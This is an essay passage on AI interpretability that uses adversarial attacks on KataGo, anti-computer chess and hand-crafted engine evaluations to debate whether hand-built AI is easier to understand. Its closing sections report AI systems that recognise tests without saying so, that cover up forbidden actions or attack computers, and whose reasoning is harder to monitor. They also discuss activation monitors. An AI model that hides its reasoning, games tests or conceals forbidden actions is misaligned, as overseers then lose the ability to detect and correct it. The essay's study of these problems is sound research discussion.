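The next adversary exploits a deeper weakness by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo fails to save the ring in time, even though the loss decides the game. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Yet amateurs can beat the adversary. Its attack also works on other strong Go programs, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help.

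Nobody had predicted this from KataGo's record against other opponents. Probing the network on ordinary games would probably not have revealed it either. McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts in AlphaZero using positions from human games, and a study like this describes how a network responds to normal play. An attacker looks for positions outside normal play, where a network can fail even if it contains every concept the study tested for.

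### Three attempts to defend KataGo

Once people knew about the trick, fixing it looked easy. A novice can learn to avoid it from a short explanation. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each:

| Defence | KataGo's search (visits per move) | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-made ring positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
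| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions, and KataGo then stopped losing to the original adversary. But the attack in the first row of the table does not use rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot capture one in return, because the capture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The network has an input that marks such illegal moves, but, as with probes, having the information did not mean that the network used it properly.

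In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had met, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of its games against the ninth version. Another new attacker won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence gave some protection. Humans see the rings in the different attacks as much alike and find them about equally easy to handle.

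The third defence tested an explanation from KataGo's developer, who had suggested that its network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. It played at about the level of the best humans but still lost to rings. They now suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents with the same blind spots, but they have not shown this.

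People can predict one class of KataGo's failures quite well, and some can produce them at will, without knowing what goes wrong inside the network. They learned to do this from an attack, not by reading the network.

### Anti-computer chess

Chess players used "anti-computer chess" against classical engines, choosing moves that exploited the engine's weaknesses even if they would not be best against a human. They usually locked the pawns together, which left little to calculate, and then prepared an attack so slowly that it lay beyond the engine's search depth.

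In the third game of Kasparov's 2003 match against X3D Fritz, the pawns were locked, and the program moved its pieces back and forth without a plan while Kasparov broke through on the other side of the board. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the leading engine, in a blitz game of well over 200 moves by keeping the position closed.

Like the attacks on KataGo, these wins exploited a class of positions that the program handles badly. But the weakness was easier to foresee. A fixed search horizon and an evaluation that barely accounts for locked pawns are both reasons to expect trouble in closed positions, where Joel Benjamin had tested Deep Blue. The wins also took more skill. Kasparov and Nakamura were among the best players in the world, while the adversary that beat KataGo would lose to a decent club player.

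This evidence doesn't show that readable engines have milder weaknesses, because Wang and colleagues attacked only neural Go programs, Fluri and colleagues used their genetic algorithm only on Leela, and Kasparov and Nakamura had to find their openings by hand. A trained adversary with millions of practice games against the hand-crafted Stockfish might well find something stranger than a locked pawn chain. However, a trick based on an overlooked capture should be harder to play on an engine whose quiescence search tries every capture.

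## Would hand-built AI be easier to understand in general?

Chess engines often come up in a wider argument about how to build AI. Some people think AI made of parts that humans design and name, such as rules, logical statements or diagrams of causes, would be easier to understand than an equally capable neural network. Others think most of this clarity comes from the names, or that nobody could build a readable program as capable as a large network.

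### Names and what they stand for

The complaint about names is much older than deep learning. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) accused fellow AI researchers of using "wishful mnemonics". The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains these as names for what an author would like a program to do, rather than what it does. For example, a researcher might call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. McDermott thought this begged the question and could mislead many people, most of all the researcher. In the passage, which *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes by way of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, he suggests calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements part of understanding.

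Eliezer Yudkowsky repeats another of McDermott's examples in *Truly Part of You*. An AI program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Changing this to IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073) makes it look much less impressive but doesn't change how the program runs. Yudkowsky would rename all the parts, leaving a reader no way to tell what the statement is about.

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, turned this into an argument about modern AI. The example is a small causal model in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The probability of any combination is

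P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

where the bar means "given". If each of the five variables has two possible values, 11 probabilities define the whole model.

The model's labels make it look very easy to interpret, but the calculation doesn't use them. The same formula, with different numbers, could describe how the season affects someone's bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If random strings replaced the labels, the model would give the same answers, but a reader would have no idea what they were about.

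Wentworth considers the objection that this model isn't meant to match labels to the world. Wentworth replies that this is probably true, but that interpretability is meant to do exactly that. Researchers who find a neuron that seems to respond to trees want to know whether it does so reliably. They would need to ask the same question about a variable labelled "tree", and the label wouldn't help them answer it. Wentworth adds that one could even call it lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody who looks at unlabelled numbers imagines that they understand them.

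In the discussion below the post, Wentworth extended the argument to large hand-written programs. Their variables also stop matching what their names suggest, and many ordinary bugs are of this kind. Texel's weight for a queen on b7 may be a chess example, since it puzzled the engine's author and seems to measure the likely loss of a pawn.

### King safety without its name

Stockfish's old hand-crafted evaluation allows a fair test of this argument. One of its routines computes king danger. Suppose someone replaces "king danger" in the code with G0017, "attackers" with G0018, and so on.

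A chess player could probably still work out what the routine was for from the rules for computing G0017. It counts the enemy pieces that attack the squares around the one piece a player can never lose, weights each kind of attacker, and lowers the total a lot if the enemy has no queen. A descriptive name saves the reader an hour or so of working this out.

However, this only recovers what the programmers had in mind. Whether G0017 *measures* safety is another matter, because safety depends on what will happen to the king. To find out, someone could do the following:

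1. Collect positions that are alike in material and in the other terms but have very different values of G0017.
2. Have a much stronger engine search each position deeply, and record whether the king gets mated or its owner has to give up material to prevent it.
3. Check that this happens more often as G0017 rises, and that it costs about as much as the formula charges.
4. Study the mismatches, where G0017 is high and nothing happens, or where it is low and the king falls.
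5. Change G0017 by hand during a search, and see whether the engine starts to neglect the king or to defend it needlessly.

None of these steps uses the names in the code or requires that a person wrote the routine. A researcher investigating a suspicious neuron in Leela would do much the same, so Wentworth is right up to this point.

The results would probably be mixed. The name "king safety", for example, reflects what the programmers intended to measure but only roughly describes what their code computes. Pálsson and Björnsson found that the hand-crafted evaluation often exaggerated the danger from an immediate rook or queen attack. G0017 also includes the difference in mobility across the whole board, which is only loosely connected to the king. Where developers tuned its constants automatically, the score may partly measure other things associated with winning.

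### What hand-built programs have besides names

A reviewer of Wentworth's post agreed with its main point but thought the title went too far. If a probabilistic program needs 5 unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, the program may still be easier in some literal sense, but nobody can interpret either. The reviewer expected that a probabilistic program with human-level general intelligence would have billions of unlabelled nodes, and suggested a milder title, to the effect that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes *too*.

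Chess engines are at the small end of this scale. G0017 has somewhat more than a dozen inputs, while each of the 256 sums in the first layer of Stockfish's 2020 network has 41,024 weights. Once the names are gone, the inputs and the weights are all unlabelled numbers, but someone could test in an afternoon what each input to G0017 does. This advantage would shrink in larger systems. In another discussion, the same reviewer compared an image classifier that has 100 million weights with one written in five million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names. The Python would be only slightly less inscrutable.

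Hand-built programs also have a structure that a reader can rely on. One commenter asked Wentworth to imagine researchers finding that a neural network runs a known algorithm on a big causal model. The commenter argued that everyone would call this huge progress, even if the causal model itself remained a mystery, and that people who build causal models directly have this progress from the start. Wentworth at least partly accepted the argument. Chess has a very close parallel. Stockfish's look-ahead is a function that anyone can open and read, whereas Jenner and colleagues needed 22,500 filtered puzzles, patching, ablation and a probe to show traces of look-ahead inside Leela's network.

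Another commenter's example was clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2. A small neural network can learn to do this with Fourier transforms, which combine waves of different frequencies, but it takes skilled researchers to discover this. One short line of Python does the same job. The reviewer replied that the comparison is unfair because the line of Python has no unlabelled parameters, and any program that copes with the real world would need some.

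Structure also makes proofs possible. Alpha-beta gives the same value as minimax, and a correct tablebase gives the right result for every ending it covers. A sceptic in the same discussion pointed out that such proofs would establish little about what an advanced AI does in the world, because no proof system contains the world. A proof system can contain chess, because the rules define the whole game. Some properties of engines that use neural networks can also be proved, so the distinction between hand-built and neural is less sharp here. Stockfish still plays only legal moves now that a network evaluates its positions, because the network doesn't determine which moves are legal. The list of inputs to the 2020 network also proves that it ignores castling rights.

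The best reply to Wentworth, at least for chess, is that nobody has to investigate whether a label reliably matches the thing it stands for. The code for a passed pawn applies the definition of one, and a knight on f5 is just as straightforward. The program's record of the game is also complete, because it stores the board and the few other facts that matter, such as castling rights and repeated positions.

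With sprinklers, unlike chess pieces, someone has to decide whether a leaking hose counts, and a sensor has to detect it. One commenter imagined an old-fashioned program that finds trees in photographs by looking for long vertical edges with brown between them. Anyone could read its rule, but it would miss birches and mistake many telegraph poles for trees. The hard part of recognising trees is getting from pixels to "tree", and a chess programmer can skip that step for the pieces.

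This limits what chess can show about AI in general. A hand-crafted chess evaluation has some of the best-defined features a hand-built system could have, so even if people find it fairly easy to read, they may not find a hand-built model of a city or a conversation easy to read. The difficulties do carry over, because a reader who can't predict a chess engine's moves from well-defined features won't do better with vague ones. Some chess terms are vague too. Players have no exact definition of king safety, space or "winnable", so the code for each is one guess among many possible ones.

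### Could a readable program be as good?

All this assumes that a readable alternative is available. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that one probably isn't, at least for AI with general abilities. AI safety writers had been using "giant inscrutable matrices" to mean the blocks of numbers that make up a neural network, often suggesting that researchers should look for something else.

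1a3orn's first argument is historical. Every known generally intelligent system consists of a huge number of simple, connected units. Evolution produced such systems in animals that are only distantly related. Programmers spent decades building specialised systems to recognise images, transcribe speech and translate, and neural networks then overtook those systems within a few years. 1a3orn doesn't consider this a proof, but would like to see what the other side predicts.

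Among systems of this type, matrices may be the easiest to read. Brain cells fire at irregular times, and anything that works that way is very hard to interpret. If the weights were physical connections in an analog device, researchers would have trouble just reading their values. When a neural network runs on a computer, anyone with access can copy every number, change it and run the calculation again.

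1a3orn also blames the difficulty on the subject matter. A model that predicts all human writing has to represent almost everything people write about, from Catholicism to Pokémon. Any other kind of model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would have to represent the same things, and 1a3orn is confident it would also be hard to understand at first.

One commenter saw a contradiction here. Interpretability research assumes that people can turn a network into something more readable. If they can, the readable version exists, and people could have tried to build it directly. 1a3orn answered that a thing can exist without anyone being able to find it. Many neural networks have an exactly equivalent decision tree, for instance, but a method that searches for decision trees might still be looking when the sun cools. (Althöfer's theorem about short evaluations has the same gap.)

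Another commenter conceded that an automatic method for building decision trees would never have produced a working chess evaluation function from scratch either. But people wrote such functions by hand, with reasonable success, until neural networks made them obsolete, and the functions would have kept improving with further work. The commenter therefore expected hand-built AI to succeed mainly in an imaginary world where everyone had given up on neural networks, because neural networks succeed sooner wherever both approaches exist.

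The chess record gives this commenter quite a lot of support. Programs with readable evaluations became far better than any human. Stockfish's developers were still improving theirs when the neural network arrived, and they stopped because the network was better, so nobody knows how good the readable version could have become. In tests by Fluri and colleagues, the hand-crafted version of Stockfish 15.1 played as well as the neural one when given fifty times as much search, and computing power gets cheaper. Hand-written programs also beat neural ones in a 2021 contest at NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game.

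But 1a3orn's claim is about readable alternatives of *equal* ability, and the record favours that claim. Hand-crafted evaluation had seventy years to develop between Shannon's formula and Stockfish 12. The first Stockfish with a small network appeared in 2019, and by the following summer the network was the better evaluator. The hand-crafted evaluation ended up about 250 Elo behind. More work could have closed some of that gap, but it would probably have made the evaluation less readable, which is a problem for the commenter. Developers had been getting stronger engines from automatic tuning and overlapping terms, and both made the weights harder to explain. In shogi, Bonanza's evaluation had 44 million weights, and a hand-crafted chess evaluation that caught up with the network might have become similarly hard to explain.

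Searching fifty times as many positions can make up for lost quality in chess because the program can use the rules to work out exactly what each move leads to. A program that has to hold a conversation can't do this, so it couldn't compensate in the same way.

1a3orn's explanation in terms of subject matter looks weaker than it did in 2023. Another commenter on the post agreed that the alternatives were hopeless but objected that networks are also confusing for reasons of their own, such as storing several concepts in the same numbers. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire has since reported evidence that design matters a great deal. Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Researchers had once found almost no neurons they could interpret in its last layer. After some ordinary improvements to the architecture,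 with size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The subject matter was also the same, so it can't explain the change.

Cammarata also looked at modern language models. A preliminary audit of one, Qwen3-32B, suggests that roughly 90% of the units examined have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an earlier model. The two figures come from different models and tools, and Cammarata warns against taking any single score too seriously. Still, if the audit's estimate is roughly right, it weakens 1a3orn's third argument and supports the main thesis, since people would have less reason to look for an alternative to matrices. But a list of neurons with one job each would be much like a list of named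 terms in a chess evaluation, and people would still have to work out what the neurons do together.

### Models designed for reading

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of readable models. Rudin's 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, is about decisions such as bail, loans and medical treatment. Researchers often train an opaque model and then fit a simpler one to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it always agreed with the original model, nobody would need the original. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, a user can't tell whether a given case is one of them.

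Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, provided that the data consist of meaningful features. One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts rearrest within two years for male defendants aged 18 to 20, for defendants aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for any defendant with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts have used. Rudin argues more generally that when data are noisy, many different models fit them about equally well, and at least one of these is likely to be simple.

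This approach has produced tools that people use. For example, doctors can use a score called 2HELPS2B to estimate the risk of seizures in seriously ill patients. The score adds up points for six items and fits on a card.

Rudin's claim is about the accuracy of single predictions, so the readable chess evaluation's loss doesn't necessarily contradict it. Small chess evaluations predict surprisingly well. In Desperado's experiment, an evaluation that counted only material predicted game results nearly as well as the full one. Errors in an evaluation matter more when an engine uses it to choose moves. The engine compares millions of scores and picks the highest, so it tends to find the positions that the evaluation overrates, and it does this again on every move. A formula for seizures makes one prediction about a patient, whose symptoms weren't chosen to suit the formula. Rudin's argument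 therefore seems strong for the decisions it is about but applies much less to systems that search or plan.

Others have tried to keep advanced AI readable by building it out of separate parts. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, proposes "predictably boundable systems", whose limits people can state in advance. Conjecture considers such systems much easier to build than an AI with the right goals. It wants to avoid what it calls "Magical" end-to-end systems and to make AI that reasons in ways people can follow. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, an introduction to the company's work, describes the goal as an AI "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

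No strong chess engine comes close to that, including the readable ones. Stockfish's old evaluation used human ideas, but the engine owed its strength to searching millions of positions a second, which no human does.

The proposal's results are hard to judge because Conjecture announced at the start that it would share few technical details, since other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. On its website, Conjecture describes training language models for specific, predictable tasks, using them sparingly as components, and automating real office workflows with "reliable AI macros". That is a more ordinary product than a machine that thinks like a person. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* objected that if Conjecture had to keep the system locked away, outsiders would have to take its safety properties on trust, as they do with black boxes. The critic also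 worried that others would copy a successful design without Conjecture's caution.

Today's Stockfish happens to follow part of this recipe. Inside a program that people wrote, it has one neural component with the narrow job of scoring positions, which the developers can replace or test separately. Under 1a3orn's post, a commenter with a background in neuroscience proposed something similar for advanced AI, with several networks and deliberately narrow connections between them. 1a3orn supported such efforts but expected them to reach a limit, arguing that flexible intelligence seems to need large parts that can do many different jobs.

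### What interpretability research now promises

The alternative is to build opaque systems and study them afterwards. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, noted that banks and operators of safety-critical systems avoid some uses of AI because nobody can fully set the limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. Amodei wrote that better interpretability could greatly improve people's ability to set bounds on possible errors.

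Some leading researchers have since set less ambitious goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now picks problems that matter for safety and measures its progress on them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Neel Nanda (2025) gave as an example Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could tell when researchers were testing it. Simple steering, of the kind that made Leela bolder in puzzles, had worked better there than more complex methods.

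Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Jack Lindsey (2026) recalls in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, that the team's main aim used to be to fully understand a network's mechanisms, by splitting the network into interpretable components and describing how these work together to produce behaviour. The team now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

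One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Until now, developers have been able to catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is a run of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining why they did so often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

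*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one of the tools for this in May. A *natural language autoencoder* starts as two copies of the language model being studied. The first copy learns to turn a set of the model's activations into a written description, and the second learns to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The pair gets more reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

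McDermott's warning also applies to these descriptions, since they are English labels for numbers and may sound right without being accurate. The reconstruction is a partial safeguard because a wrong description should make the activations harder to recover, whereas the label in the happiness program could change without affecting anything else. But nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true or clear to a human reader, and the two copies could in principle end up using a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

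*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) shows why such checks matter. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found signs of brain activity because it didn't correct for the number of places it tested. Several popular interpretability methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If a method finds "king safety" in a network that can't play chess, the label doesn't describe anything the network has learned. Jenner and colleagues guarded against this by running their probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, where it mostly failed.

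According to Lindsey, the worry that written reasoning will reveal less also makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Such a monitor could catch some bad behaviour as it happens, but it wouldn't set the limits that Amodei hoped for.
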